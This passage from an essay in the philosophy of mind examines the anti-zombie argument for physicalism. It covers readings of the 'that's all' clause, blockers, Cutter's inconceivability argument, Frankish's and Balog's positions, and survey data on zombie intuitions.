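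Whether a world is minimal depends on which other worlds are possible, so the minimality reading is less modest than it seems. Suppose the four-particle world contains a tingle. If the same particles could exist without a tingle, the tingle did not have to be there, and the world is not minimal. If they could not, the tingle belongs to the minimal world just as the table does. So nobody can tell that a conscious world is minimal by considering that world alone. On Jackson's wording, anyone who grants that a minimal world with a tingle is possible has granted that the particles necessitate the tingle.

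Some philosophers instead rank worlds and call a world minimal if no other world that satisfies P ranks below it. The two definitions can give different results. Suppose that the four particles necessitate a tingle but leave open whether it is warm or cold. The warm world and the cold world each contain a specific kind of tingle that they did not have to contain, so neither is minimal on Jackson's wording.

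*A note on the definition of physicalism* uses a case of this kind, with inverted colour experiences, to criticise Jackson's definition. If our world has no minimal physical duplicates, it is trivially true that all of them are duplicates in every respect. Physicalism would then count as true even though physics does not fix what anyone feels. The paper repairs the definition by adding the requirement that our world has a minimal physical duplicate.

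However, if we rank worlds by their positive facts, the warm world and the cold world are both minimal, because neither has all the positive facts of the other. PT is then true in both, but "something feels a warm tingle" is true in only one. This would undermine step 3, which assumes that all minimal physical duplicates are alike. Someone could grant that a purely physical world with exactly our experiences is possible and still deny that our physics fixes which experiences occur. Step 3 therefore needs a T that excludes alternatives as well as additions, as Jackson's wording does.

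Frankish's bareness reading defines "physical" partly in modal terms. If the tingle counts as physical only because it could not vary independently of the particles, then supposing that the world is bare means supposing that the tingle could not vary in this way. Frankish replies that we can instead imagine that experiences are nothing over and above microphysical properties, for example because each experience is identical to some physical event. The claim about other worlds then follows from what we imagine without being part of it. Physicalism, he writes, "entails a modal thesis, but need not be conceived as one". His reply is plausible for identity, but the claim about other worlds then follows from the identity rather than from the general ban on non-physical properties.

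### The clause in *Constructing the World*

Chalmers returned to such clauses in *Constructing the World* (2012), which asks how much one could work out from a limited stock of truths. He imagines a "cosmoscope", a device that conveys all physical truths, all truths about experience, and the user's own place and time. deRosset explains in *Review of David Chalmers's Constructing the World* (2015) that a user still could not work out that there are no ghosts. Chalmers discusses several clauses that might fill the gap and settles on the claim that all positive truths follow a priori from this information. An ideal reasoner could see that "There are ghosts", which is a positive claim, does not follow a priori from the information, and so could conclude from the clause that there are no ghosts.

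A sentence is "positive" if, whenever it holds in a world, it also holds in every world that outstrips that one. In Chalmers's *Glossary (for Constructing the World)*, one world outstrips another if it contains a duplicate of the other as a proper part.

The clause is neutral between physicalism and dualism because the cosmoscope's information already includes the truths about experience. If we attached the same clause to P alone, it would no longer be neutral, because T would then be the claim that every positive truth follows a priori from physics. Anyone who supposed that PT and Q were true would already be supposing that physics entails experience a priori. Type-B physicalists think that physics necessitates experience but does not entail it a priori, so they would have to say that T is false of our world even though everything in it is physical.

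DeRosset doubts that the clause can do everything Chalmers wants. Suppose that temperature is, by definition, whatever best plays a certain causal role, and that the average kinetic energy of molecules plays it. We could make "temperature is average kinetic energy" false by adding a non-physical "caloric fluid" that plays the role better. We could also make its negation false by adding the right things to a world where the negation is true. So neither the statement nor its negation is positive, and it is unclear how a clause about positive truths helps us derive the statement. A functionalist who defines pain as whatever best plays the pain role seems to have the same problem with "pain is this pattern of nerve-cell firing".

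### Readings that describe a single world

On the identity reading, T concerns only what exists in one world. If the four-particle world contains a tingle, that tingle is identical to some physical property, presumably one involving all four particles. Brown then derives □(P → Q) from the necessity of identity, which is not part of what one conceives.

Vandenhombergh (2017) supports this contrast in *Inconceivable physicalism*. He notes that Marton and Sturgeon, who begin with the conceivability of □(P → Q), need strong assumptions about how possible worlds are related, such as those of S5. An argument that begins with the conceivability of "this firing pattern is that searing pain" needs only the assumption that the two names keep their reference from world to world, so if they name the same thing in some possible world, they name the same thing in ours.

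But the identity reading makes the table controversial. Some philosophers identify a table with its particles in their arrangement. Others object that the table could survive the replacement of a particle, whereas the original arrangement of those particular particles could not. If they are right, the table may not be identical to anything physical in Brown's sense, even though particles arranged in that way must compose a table. P and T would then contradict each other even without an angel. Taken literally, Brown's formula also requires the table to be a property. It would be more natural to let p range over physical objects and events too.

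Identifying pain in general with a physical property also implies that, if the identity holds in every world, nothing could feel pain without having that property. Many physicalists would not welcome this, because physicalism as defined earlier requires only that our physics be enough for pain, and Frankish wanted to allow for pains with a different basis. Physicalists can avoid the implication by counting functional properties as physical, or by identifying only particular pains with particular physical events, as Vandenhombergh does.

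On the fundamentality reading, the table is not a problem, because it exists but is derivative. This reading also excludes a tingle that arises through an extra law, since P would leave that law out. But to get entailment, we also need the principle that the whole fundamental truth about a world necessitates everything else that is true there. Physicalists accept this principle. A dualist could reject it, and could then grant that one purely physical world contains a derivative tingle while another with the same fundamental truths does not. Few dualists would find this attractive, because they usually think experience is fundamental.

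Brown mentions the fundamentality reading but passes over it, because explaining what "fundamental" means would probably run into the same problem as before. The worry is justified if fundamental truths are defined as those that necessitate all the others, since T would then again be a claim about all possible worlds. It is less serious if we can understand "fundamental" independently, for instance in terms of which facts hold because of others.

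### An angel that has to exist

The angel considered so far could have been absent. Suppose instead that every possible world with these four particles also contains an angel, as a brute fact about what is possible. Chalmers discusses a similar case, a God who exists necessarily. Such a God exists in every possible world, so the physical truths would necessitate God's existence, but God would presumably still be non-physical.

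On the minimality, bareness and necessitation readings, T does not exclude this angel. The world has to contain it, its properties never vary independently of the particles, and P necessitates that it exists. The identity and fundamentality readings do exclude it. On those readings, PT would be true in no world, because the particles cannot exist without the angel.

Someone who accepts CP has a reason to deny that such an angel is possible, because the particles seem conceivable without it. Still, the case shows that the first three readings support at most the conclusion that physics necessitates experience. Concluding that experience is itself physical requires a stricter reading or a further argument, which matters for Cortesi's step from "nothing else" to identity.

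| Reading of T | Does the table survive? | Does an angel that has to exist survive? | Can a dualist who accepts CP grant that PT and Q are ideally conceivable together? | Why □(PT → Q) follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimality | Yes | Yes | Not on Jackson's wording | A minimal world contains only what P requires |
| Bareness | Yes | Yes | No | Physical properties cannot vary independently of the microphysics |
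| Necessitation | Yes | Yes | No | T already includes it |
| Identity | Only if it is identical to something physical | No | Only by denying that identities are necessary | Identities are necessary |
| Fundamentality | Yes | No | Only by denying that the fundamental truths necessitate the rest | The fundamental truths necessitate the rest |

### Whether both arguments need the clause

Defenders of the zombie argument can avoid choosing among these readings because, as Chalmers points out, they do not need T if Q is a positive truth. A possible world with our physics and without our experiences refutes physicalism whether or not it also contains angels, so "P and not Q" is enough. They need T only if Q is a negative truth, such as "nobody feels a certain kind of pain". Then "P and not Q" describes a world with our physics where somebody feels that pain, and physicalists can allow for such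 a world by saying the pain there is non-physical.

Defenders of the anti-zombie argument cannot drop T in the same way, because dualists accept "P and Q" too. Frankish considers the objection that T makes anti-zombies harder to conceive of than zombies. He replies that it is not clear why it should, and that both require conceiving of an absence, of experiences in the case of zombies and of non-physical properties in the case of anti-zombies.

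Chalmers's own defence of zombies gives this reply some support. Some critics say zombies are not positively conceivable, because when we try to imagine one we imagine only a physical body, which conscious beings have too. Chalmers answers that absences are easy to conceive. We can clearly imagine a world without angels, or a world with one particle and nothing else. The second example includes a "that's all" clause, so anyone who accepts it cannot object that such clauses are inconceivable in general.

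A dualist may still object that the two absences are different. To conceive of a zombie, we remove experience, which we can identify directly. To conceive of an anti-zombie, we remove everything non-physical but have to keep experience, although it is disputed whether experience is among the things removed. But a physicalist can make the same complaint about zombies. If experiences are brain events, anyone who removes them while trying to keep the brain intact is trying to keep something they have removed. Frankish's reply therefore succeeds as far as the absences are concerned. The remaining difference is that only the anti-zombie argument depends on the wording of T.

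Vandenhombergh's approach avoids even this difference. If a searing pain is identical to a certain firing pattern, that holds whether or not there are also angels, so we can conceive of the identity without any totality clause. P implies that the firing pattern exists, and if the pattern is the pain, P necessitates that the pain exists. But the dualist must now grant that an identity between a pain and a physical event is conceivable, rather than that a purely physical conscious world is, and the argument covers only one experience at a time.

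### Blockers

The ghosts and angels so far add something to a world without taking anything away. Hawthorne's paper raised the problem of additions that prevent something else from existing, now known as blockers. *A note on the definition of physicalism* gives the example of a benevolent angel whose spell changes nothing physical but stops everyone from feeling pain. In the four-particle world, we can suppose that the particles give rise to a tingle unless an angel prevents it.

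If blockers are possible, one possible world has the particles and a tingle, and another has the same particles but also an angel that blocks the tingle. The second world does not seem to be minimal, because of the angel. Every minimal physical duplicate would then have the tingle, so physicalism would be true by Jackson's definition. Yet the particles alone don't guarantee the tingle, which also depends on the angel's absence. In symbols, □(PT → Q) is true but □(P → Q) is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, physicalism intuitively seems false in such a case.

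Stephan Leuenberger disagrees. He thinks physicalism is compatible with the possibility of blockers, and he uses this to answer the zombie argument. On his view, when we seem to conceive of zombies, we are conceiving of worlds where something non-physical prevents experience. He ranks worlds by their fundamental facts. If experience is not fundamental, the world with the tingle has only the fundamental facts about the particles, while the blocked world also has fundamental facts about the angel. The blocked world therefore ranks higher than the world with the tingle, so it is not minimal.

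*A note on the definition of physicalism* objects that this ranking fails whether or not experience is fundamental. If experience is not fundamental, the warm world and the cold world have the same fundamental facts, so each ranks no higher than the other. In a proper ranking, that could happen only if they were the same world. If experience is fundamental, the world with the tingle has a fundamental fact that the blocked world lacks, so the world with the tingle no longer ranks lower. The paper concludes that physicalism is incompatible with blockers. Jackson's own wording, strictly applied, supports this conclusion. The blocked world shows that the particles can exist without the tingle, so the world with the tingle contains more than it must.

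The same is true of the bareness and necessitation readings, since they also require that the tingle could not be missing while the particles stayed the same. The identity reading makes blockers impossible, because no spell could remove the tingle and leave the physical property it is identical to. Only the fundamentality reading allows blockers. Chalmers's definition in terms of positive features also avoids the problem, because a blocked world is a physical duplicate of ours that lacks some of our world's positive features. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* lists this as one of several possible responses and treats the question as open.

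The outcome also affects whether the zombie argument can do without T. Chalmers can drop it only if physicalists must hold that P alone necessitates every positive truth about experience. If Leuenberger is right, physicalists can accept that some worlds have our physics and no experience, as long as something blocks experience there. Defenders of the zombie argument would then have to specify that nothing blocks experience in the zombie world, and they too would need to say what "nothing else" means.

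## Whether a purely physical conscious world is ideally conceivable

On any reading of T, the derivation requires the premise that PT and Q are ideally conceivable together. Defenders of this premise say that the combination contains no contradiction and that our idea of experience doesn't imply that experience is non-physical. Most opponents accept that the combination seems conceivable at first, but doubt that it would still seem so after better reasoning.

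### The case for anti-zombies

According to Frankish, anti-zombies are negatively conceivable if, for all we can tell a priori, the felt qualities of experience might be physical. He sees no obvious contradiction in this. He cites John Locke, who remarked in the seventeenth century that we cannot rule out a priori that God could give systems of matter the power to perceive and think. This remark supports Frankish's case only if arranging the matter would have been enough to produce that power. If God had to add the power to the matter's physical properties, the result would be the enriched world, which dualists already find conceivable.

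Someone might reply that our concept of experience is, on analysis, a concept of something non-physical. Frankish allows that philosophers may have such a concept, but thinks physicalists need not use it. They can define phenomenal properties neutrally, as the properties we attend to when we introspect and refer to when we talk about what our experiences are like. Brown, in *Shombies and Illuminati*, likewise holds that we cannot tell from our grasp of experience whether it is physical. He thinks that type-A dualists, who disagree, have simply defined experience as non-physical.

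A dualist can accept the neutral definition and still object. Suppose I am thinking of a circle. A listener who knows it only as "the shape I have in mind" cannot rule out that it has corners, but I can. Similarly, the description "whatever we attend to in introspection" may leave open whether experience is physical, but Q instead contains the concept of pain that we get from being in pain, which does not leave this open.

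Frankish also thinks anti-zombies are positively conceivable. Conceiving of them only requires combining the idea of a bare physical duplicate with the idea of consciousness, which seems no harder than separating the two. He admits that people resist this when they attend to an experience and ask how it could be just a brain state. He replies that difficulty is irrelevant. It is much harder to imagine that Ronald Reagan and Freddie Mercury were the same person than that they were different people, but both are equally conceivable in the primary sense. He also attributes the resistance to how phenomenal concepts work. We use them in introspection, they tend to call up sensory images, and we can acquire them only by having the right experiences. Physical concepts have none of these features, so people naturally assume that the two kinds of concept stand for different properties, though this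 does not follow.

Frankish then sketches how a concept of experience could refer to a physical state. Many philosophers think phenomenal concepts refer directly, without relying on some other property that happens to go with the experience. Suppose a certain firing pattern in someone's brain regularly triggers their concept of pain. On a causal theory of reference, the concept refers to the pattern because the pattern regularly triggers it. On a causal-historical theory, the concept refers to the pattern because a process of selection made it an indicator of that pattern. Either way, a creature physically identical to us could think about its pains by how they feel and thereby refer to physical states.

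Frankish concedes that we do not know whether these causal connections exist. This matters even though the question is a priori, because we are asking whether our actual physics could be enough for consciousness, and we do not yet know all of that physics. So he cannot be sure that his picture is coherent, but he points out that nobody knows it to be incoherent. That is enough for prima facie conceivability but not for ideal conceivability.

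Brown says he can imagine using brain science and a theory of consciousness to discover that we are shombies (anti-zombies). The theory could be the higher-order theory, on which a mental state is conscious when one is aware of being in it. But as in the case of the mathematicians announcing a proof, he may be imagining only evidence that experience is physical, without imagining how it could be physical.

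### Balog on purely physical minds

Balog defends only the negative conceivability of purely physical minds. She thinks we can see immediately that zombies are negatively conceivable, without considering how the brain or anything else physical works. This is because phenomenal concepts are direct but also "substantial". They seem to reveal what an experience essentially is, but we can never tell that one applies just from the meaning of a description of a brain or behaviour.

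Balog thinks purely physical minds appear negatively conceivable for the same reasons. If the meaning of our concept of pain doesn't link it to any physical description, then nothing in that concept contradicts the claim that pain is a physical or functional property. Perhaps even a conscious rock is conceivable. If our concept of experience requires some cognitive structure, that rules out rocks, but we can still identify experiences with physical states that have the required structure. And if we can conceive of these identities, she sees no reason we could not also conceive that nothing non-physical exists.

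She nevertheless thinks CP leaves physicalists with more work to do. If zombies are conceivable and CP is true, then a priori reasoning rules out purely physical minds, however coherent they look. To defend such minds, physicalists need a wider theory of concepts and possibility that explains how CP could be false. Her own theory is that when we think of a present pain as pain, the pain itself is part of the thought, much as a quotation contains the words it quotes. This would explain why the thought seems to reveal what pain is, and why we cannot deduce it from a physical description, even if pain is physical. So we need a philosophical theory to make a stable case for purely physical minds, although we can tell immediately that zombies are negatively conceivable.

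This defence cannot help someone who wants to show that physics entails consciousness a priori. Balog allows for purely physical minds by allowing that CP could fail, but the second step of the derivation relies on CP. She also accepts that zombies are conceivable, which the derivation is meant to refute. Completing the derivation requires a defence of step 1 that is compatible with CP.

Balog finds some reason to think that anti-zombies are as positively conceivable as zombies, but she leaves open whether we have a clear and distinct conception of a purely physical mind. She expects a stalemate, because each side can defend itself on its own principles and she knows of no neutral principle that would settle the matter.

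### Is the combination incoherent?

Marton's and Sturgeon's arguments start from a claim about all possible worlds. In reply, Chalmers grants that materialism about consciousness may be prima facie negatively conceivable, but not that it is obviously conceivable in any stronger sense. Many people find it very hard to imagine that consciousness is a physical process. Chalmers does not think this is obvious enough to be a premise against materialism, but he does not think materialists can use the opposite claim as a premise either. If CP is a priori, he says, the conceivability of zombies gives us an a priori argument against materialism, so materialism would not be ideally conceivable even in the negative sense.

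Frankish replies that this only sets one intuition against another. Someone who starts from anti-zombies can argue in the same way that zombies are not ideally conceivable. He sees no reason to allow claims about zombies as premises and ban claims about anti-zombies. But we would have a reason if the evidence that zombies are conceivable were better. Even if conceivability is all or nothing, as Frankish says, our confidence that something is conceivable comes in degrees. If one of two incompatible scenarios seems clearly coherent and the other merely not obviously incoherent, it is reasonable to give up the second.

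In *Why phenomenal zombies are conceivable whereas anti-zombies are not*, Sepetyi (2019) tries to show that the evidence is unequal in this way. He asks us to start with a purely physical copy of a human being, which consists only of atoms, their arrangements and their movements, none of which involves anything subjective. When we then attribute experiences to the copy, we seem to add something that was not there before, but "purely physical" rules out additions. Sepetyi concludes that a copy with experiences is no longer purely physical.

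But we could say the same about a table. If we describe an arrangement of particles and then say that there is a table, our description gets longer, but we have not necessarily added anything to the world. The question is whether experience is like the table. Sepetyi answers that there is an explanatory gap for experience, because no physical account entails it a priori. He then presents physicalists with a dilemma. If they accept the gap, they have a reason to think anti-zombies incoherent and no similar reason to think zombies incoherent. If they deny it, they have already denied that zombies are conceivable, so they do not need the anti-zombie argument.

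The first half of this dilemma needs a further premise, because PT can fail to entail Q a priori without contradicting Q. Type-B physicalists, for example, think that a priori reasoning from PT leaves both Q and its negation open. To get a contradiction, Sepetyi assumes that whatever is metaphysically necessary is also a priori, an assumption close to CP. He can then argue that if physics made experience necessary, it would entail experience a priori, and that it does not. But to deny this a priori entailment is just to claim that zombies are conceivable. So his argument spells out Chalmers's reply without adding independent support for it.

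The second half is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to learn something from the anti-zombie argument. A valid argument can be useful even though its premises imply its conclusion, but not to someone who could have no reason to accept the premises without already accepting the conclusion. Defenders of step 1 therefore need a reason to find PT and Q coherent together other than the belief that physics entails experience.

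The phrase "purely physical" causes part of the trouble. *Understanding (Zombie) Conceivability Arguments* (2009), a blog post, argues that we should specify what we are conceiving in terms that neither side disputes. It criticizes another of Brown's parodies, about "zoombies", which match us in every non-physical respect but lack consciousness. If the list of non-physical truths is empty, as physicalists think, a world that matches it and lacks consciousness is easy to conceive but proves nothing against dualism. If the list includes truths about experience, as dualists think, such a world is contradictory. Anti-zombies are easier to describe in neutral terms, because both sides accept P. We can also keep the disputed word "physical" out of T by reading T as the claim that P is the whole fundamental truth. PT then contradicts Q only if experience has to be fundamental, and Sepetyi's formula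 gives us no reason to think so.

### Cutter's inconceivability argument

Cutter (2023), in *The Inconceivability Argument*, opposes physicalism without relying on zombies. His argument is about whether experience could hold "wholly in virtue of" physical truths. Philosophers call this relation grounding. For example, if some teenagers dance and drink to loud music, a party exists in virtue of what they are doing. Let Φ be any collection of physical truths. The argument is as follows:

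1. It is inconceivable that Q holds wholly in virtue of Φ.
2. If this is inconceivable, then Q does not hold wholly in virtue of Φ.
3. If Q does not hold wholly in virtue of any collection of physical truths, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

"Inconceivable" here means "not ideally positively conceivable". To conceive of a grounding claim in this sense, one has to imagine a situation and recognise it as one in which the claim is true. Imagining something that happens to entail the claim is not enough. Cutter counts only truths about structure and change as physical, so he does not think he refutes Russellian monism.

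Cutter supports premise 1 by comparing cases. We can conceive of a worm wriggling wholly in virtue of the movements of particles, a traffic jam existing in virtue of the way cars slow down, or a man being dead in virtue of what has stopped working in his body. We may be unable to picture every car, but a better imagination would fix that. But we cannot conceive of a traffic jam existing wholly in virtue of a bearded man's saying "abra kadabra". He might cause one, but the jam could not consist in his saying those words. Nor can we conceive of a lump of matter being pink, or having an experience of pink, wholly in virtue of being round. These cases are simple, so our failure to conceive of them is not due to a lack of imaginative power.

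Cutter then adds to the physical description in stages. If shape alone cannot be conceived to ground an experience of pink, he thinks, neither can changing shapes, changing shapes with causal relations between them, or finally any abstract mathematical structure one might add. A physicalist can reply that a brain differs from a round lump in many ways at once, and that all these additions together might help even if we cannot see how any single one could. Cutter admits that his reasoning is far from conclusive and recommends humility about ideal conceivability. He thinks premise 1 is about as well supported as the claim that zombies are conceivable.

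Cutter supports premise 2 with two principles about the intelligibility of reality. The first is that physical truths are conceivable. The second is that if one thing holds in virtue of another, and we can conceive of both, then we can in principle conceive of the one holding in virtue of the other. These principles are weaker than the claim that a possible mind could conceive of every truth, which Cutter does not make because there may be fundamental properties that no mind can grasp. A counterexample to the second principle would be an ordinary fact that holds wholly in virtue of three pebbles lying at equal distances from one another, although no possible mind could conceive of it holding in virtue of that. Cutter knows of no plausible counterexample outside the case of experience, and he regards an exception for experience alone as special pleading. Premise 3 follows from his definition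 of physicalism as the view that physical truths fully ground truths about experience.

Cutter also argues that anyone who accepts the zombie argument must accept his premises. Suppose they thought it conceivable that Q holds wholly in virtue of Φ. By CP, this would be possible. Since whatever grounds a truth also necessitates it, it would be possible that Φ necessitates Q. By S5, Φ would in fact necessitate Q. But then zombies would be impossible, because P includes everything in Φ. Defenders of the zombie argument must therefore accept premise 1. They also have no reason to reject premise 2, since they already believe that Q does not hold in virtue of physical truths.

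According to Cutter, someone could accept his argument and reject the zombie argument, because there may be independent counterexamples to CP involving sets and composite objects. He is inclined to think, for example, that we can conceive of the worm's particles moving as they do without composing a worm, although they do compose one. His argument depends instead on whether we can conceive of something existing in virtue of particles. He thinks we can do this with the worm but not with an experience of pink.

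Cutter's proof that defenders of zombies must accept premise 1 reverses the anti-zombie argument. Frankish and Brown start from the conceivability of a physical basis for experience and conclude that zombies are impossible, while Cutter starts from the possibility of zombies and concludes that such a basis is inconceivable. The proof therefore gives no independent reason to reject anti-zombies, which leaves the comparison of cases as the only such reason.

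### Whether failing to imagine something rules it out

If Cutter's first premise is true, nobody can positively conceive of an anti-zombie world, at least if its experiences must exist in virtue of its physics. But this does not by itself make such a world negatively inconceivable. For example, we may be unable to imagine what would make a long arithmetical statement true and also be unable to refute it. Balog defends only the negative conceivability of purely physical minds, so she can accept that premise. Brown cannot accept it as easily, because he writes in *Shombies and Illuminati* that shombies also seem positively conceivable.

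There are two ways to close this gap. One is to accept a view Chalmers is inclined to hold, that whatever is ideally negatively conceivable is also ideally positively conceivable. If so, anti-zombies are ideally conceivable in both senses or in neither. The other is to add Cutter's premise 2. If both of his premises are a priori, then a priori reasoning shows that physical truths do not ground experience, and on most readings of T this rules out the conjunction of PT and Q. But anyone who argues this way has rejected anti-zombies by refuting physicalism.

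If physicalists fall back on the claim that anti-zombies are negatively conceivable, they need the version of CP that covers negative conceivability. Chalmers says that the argument against materialism needs only the positive version. A dualist could therefore accept only the positive version and hold that we can positively conceive of zombies but not of anti-zombies. The zombie argument would then succeed and the anti-zombie argument would fail, even if nobody ever found a contradiction in the idea of an anti-zombie.

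An identity theorist may object that Cutter has examined the wrong relation. If a pain is a firing pattern, it is misleading to say that the pain occurs in virtue of the pattern. Similarly, Freddie Mercury was Farrokh Bulsara, so he did not sing in virtue of Bulsara's singing. This objection avoids premise 1 as worded, but a similar difficulty remains. To conceive positively of the identity, we would have to imagine the firing pattern and recognise it as the pain. People who ask how this feeling could be just a brain state are saying that they cannot do this.

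Imagining the physical side can also be hard. Cutter concedes that it is difficult to imagine something that has only structure, without any qualitative "filling" such as solidity or greyness. He does not need to, because he asks only whether structural truths could ground experience, and we can imagine a cube next to a sphere even if we cannot help giving them a colour. But someone who wants to imagine an anti-zombie world positively has to imagine a world that contains nothing beyond its physics, which is harder than Cutter's task if physics describes only structure.

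### Frankish's two conditions

Frankish thinks dualists cannot reject anti-zombies without making the zombie argument either circular or pointless. He demands a reason for rejecting them that does not depend on the claim that zombies are conceivable and is not enough by itself to refute physicalism.

The independence condition rules out the reply that anti-zombies are inconceivable, by CP, because zombies are conceivable. Frankish's reason for the other condition is that the zombie argument would otherwise be redundant. Its premises together entail that anti-zombies are inconceivable, so we should not be more confident in the premises than in the inconceivability of anti-zombies. If our only reason for thinking anti-zombies inconceivable is a separate proof of dualism, we can be confident in the premises only as far as we trust that proof, and the zombie argument adds nothing to it.

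Frankish tests the demand on what David Papineau calls the transparency thesis, that if two concepts refer directly to the same thing, we can know a priori that they do. "Water" and "H2O" are no exception, because "water" refers indirectly, as the clear, drinkable liquid around us. A dualist could use the thesis to argue that phenomenal and microphysical concepts refer to different things, since both refer directly and we cannot know a priori that they refer to the same things.

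Frankish replies that the thesis may also be unwelcome to dualists. Some of them hope to explain experience by deeper non-physical properties, but if the thesis is true, our phenomenal concepts can refer to the same properties as the directly referring concepts of such a theory only if we can know a priori that they do. He adds that the thesis looks implausible if causal or historical facts determine what phenomenal concepts refer to, because we have no a priori access to those facts. But his main point is that the thesis would not help even if it were true. Together with the other two claims, it already implies that physicalism is false, so it violates the second condition.

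Someone might object that CP entails the transparency thesis, so people who use the anti-zombie argument cannot reject that thesis. Frankish considers this irrelevant, since he is asking what defenders of zombies have to show. But it matters to anyone who uses the anti-zombie argument to reach its conclusion. They accept CP, so they cannot allow that a complete physical description leaves it open a priori whether anyone is in pain. Frankish's causal sketch meets this requirement only if we can know a priori that pain is whatever causes our thoughts about pain in the right way. Then we could find that cause in P and deduce that someone is in pain, but we would be picking out pain by what it does and not directly by how it feels. If the causal theory is not a priori, the sketch supports type-B physicalism, as Balog's theory does.

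### Whether the demand is fair

Frankish's independence condition is reasonable if zombies and anti-zombies start out equally plausible, but too strict otherwise. Every valid argument has premises that rule out some alternatives, and we do not usually require a separate refutation of each one. Someone who sees clearly that zombies are coherent, and has only a vague impression that anti-zombies are, can use the first judgement to correct the second. A physicalist with the opposite impressions can do the reverse.

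No reason to think that anti-zombies are negatively inconceivable could meet the other condition. If a priori reasoning rules out PT and Q together, then at least one of P, T and Q is false. P is true by definition, and we know from our own case that Q is true. So T is false, and our world is not purely physical. Frankish suspects that any attempt to show that anti-zombies are incoherent would face this problem, but the problem follows from what he asks for and does not reveal a weakness peculiar to dualism.

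Physicalists are in the same position. Frankish says that anyone who endorses the anti-zombie argument must likewise rule out zombies, and suggests that functionalism might do this. But functionalism rules out zombies only if a physical duplicate of a conscious being also duplicates the functions that matter for consciousness. Together, functionalism and this premise imply that every physical duplicate of us is conscious, which on Frankish's own assumptions makes consciousness physical. They therefore refute dualism without the anti-zombie argument.

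For positive conceivability, a dualist can meet both conditions. Cutter's comparison of the worm with the experience of pink does not mention zombies. Premise 1 alone does not refute physicalism, since there might be truths that nobody can positively conceive. Someone who accepts premise 1 can consistently hold that zombies are positively conceivable and anti-zombies are not. Frankish could still say that the zombie argument is redundant, because premises 1 and 2 lead directly to dualism without it. Cutter would not object, since he thinks his own argument is better. But a redundant argument can be sound, and someone who doubts premise 2 may find the zombie argument more convincing.

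### What people judge when asked

The dispute therefore depends partly on whether zombies are more clearly coherent than anti-zombies. In *Shombies and Illuminati*, Brown reports a discussion in which Chalmers said that ordinary people strongly feel that zombies are conceivable before they learn any theory, but might need a lot of theory to feel the same about shombies. Brown replied that some of his students seem to have the shombie intuition without any theory. He wondered what an experiment would find, but doubted that the result would matter, since nobody would take seriously the complaint that one needs advanced physics to see how the Earth could go round the Sun.

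In *Zombie Intuitions*, Fischer and Sytsma tested their suspicion that the word "zombie" makes people think of film monsters without an inner life, even when a philosopher has explained that the creature is physically just like us. They recruited native English speakers from North America with little or no training in philosophy. Of 638 people, 247 passed the checks on attention and comprehension.

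Participants read about future scientists who scan a person and build an exact physical copy, molecule by molecule. The copy behaves just like the original, but "all is dark inside". The story called the copy a "zombie" for one group and a "duplicate" for the other. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the copy on a seven-point scale. Fischer and Sytsma did not ask whether the creature was conceivable, because a preliminary study had shown that lay people do not use the word as philosophers do. In that study, ratings of whether a scenario was conceivable had no clear relation to ratings of whether it was contradictory.

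To count as having conceived of a zombie, a participant had to agree that the copy had the same kind of brain and behaved in the same way, and also deny that it was conscious. Of the 188 people who accepted the physical and behavioural match, these proportions denied each statement about consciousness:

| Statement about the copy | Called "zombie" (93 people) | Called "duplicate" (95 people) |
|---|---|---|
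| It could have conscious experiences | 32.3% | 20.0% |
| It would have an inner mental life, with feelings and emotions | 39.8% | 20.0% |
| It would be sentient and experience its surroundings | 31.2% | 15.8% |
| There is something it would feel like to be it | 31.2% | 22.1% |

The differences were statistically significant for the first three statements but not for the last, which many participants seem not to have understood as philosophers do. Fischer and Sytsma conclude that the label accounts for up to half of the apparent conceivability of zombies, and that for most lay people zombies are not even prima facie positively conceivable. Liu (2022), in *All is Dark Inside*, rightly separates these two findings. The effect of the label is a reason to avoid the word "zombie", but the low figures for "duplicate" bear more directly on Chalmers's claim about what ordinary people find intuitive.

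Chalmers (2022) finds the effect of the label unsurprising. He counts about five places where the "zombie" version reinforces the absence of consciousness, whereas the "duplicate" version has only one brief mention of darkness inside. On this view, the participants were partly following the story they had read. The "duplicate" figures are also hard to interpret, because people may have missed or reinterpreted that one mention. Fischer and Sytsma found that some people take "all is dark inside" to mean that someone is full of bad thoughts and feelings.

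Frankish, in *Zombies, duplicates, and theories of consciousness*, likes the result but thinks that "duplicate" may be biased too. Participants should have imagined a bare duplicate but may have imagined a rich one, which has whatever normally accompanies its physical properties under our laws of nature. If we imagine a duplicate of a fire, we naturally assume that it burns. A dualist who believes that laws of nature link brains to experiences would also expect a molecular copy of a person to be conscious. So the experiment does not show that people find anti-zombies conceivable. The story did not include T, so participants who thought the copy was conscious may have accepted only "P and Q", which dualists also accept.

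Fischer and Sytsma also report studies by Rodrigo Diaz that come closer to the claim anti-zombies require. He asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "The feeling of pain is just neural activity", which named a brain region, and only about 20 to 25 per cent disagreed. *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* notes that Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo had earlier asked people whether science could one day fully explain various conscious phenomena, and that average agreement was above the midpoint for most of them. These results count against the view that common sense is firmly dualist. But people can think that pain is neural activity without having checked whether the idea is ideally coherent.

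Professional philosophers are more likely to consider zombies conceivable. In the PhilPapers survey that David Bourget and Chalmers published in 2014, about 60 per cent of respondents did, while 16 per cent considered them inconceivable. The rest were undecided, did not know the literature well enough or found the question unclear. Fischer and Sytsma point out that the question used the word "zombies" and did not distinguish positive from negative conceivability. We also cannot infer from these figures how many philosophers find anti-zombies conceivable, since a type-B physicalist would say that both zombies and anti-zombies are.

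### Brown's proposal to put a priori arguments aside

Brown thinks neither side is yet entitled to its premise. In *The Conceivability of Shombies*, he accuses defenders of zombies of moving without justification from "zombies seem conceivable to me" to "zombies are ideally conceivable". Those defenders would say he was begging the question if he made the same move with shombies. Since he is willing to grant CP, he holds that only one of the two scenarios can be ideally conceivable, and he thinks we can't find out which a priori. People's intuitions seem to follow the theory they already accept, perhaps without their noticing.

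Brown concludes that we should give a priori arguments for and against physicalism a low priority, and work on brain science and specific theories of consciousness. He does not deny that an ideal reasoner could settle the question a priori. Someone who knew all the physics might be able to deduce that water is H2O, but chemists discovered it by experiment, without help from a priori arguments. Brown expects the same to happen with consciousness.

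A reader of the post asked what empirical finding could decide the matter, since no brain scan will show whether experience is identical to brain activity or merely accompanies it. Balog puts the worry more precisely, noting that if every physical event has a physical cause, physicalists and dualists expect the same correlations between brain states and experiences. They disagree only about whether those correlations hold by metaphysical necessity or by a law of nature, which no observation could settle.

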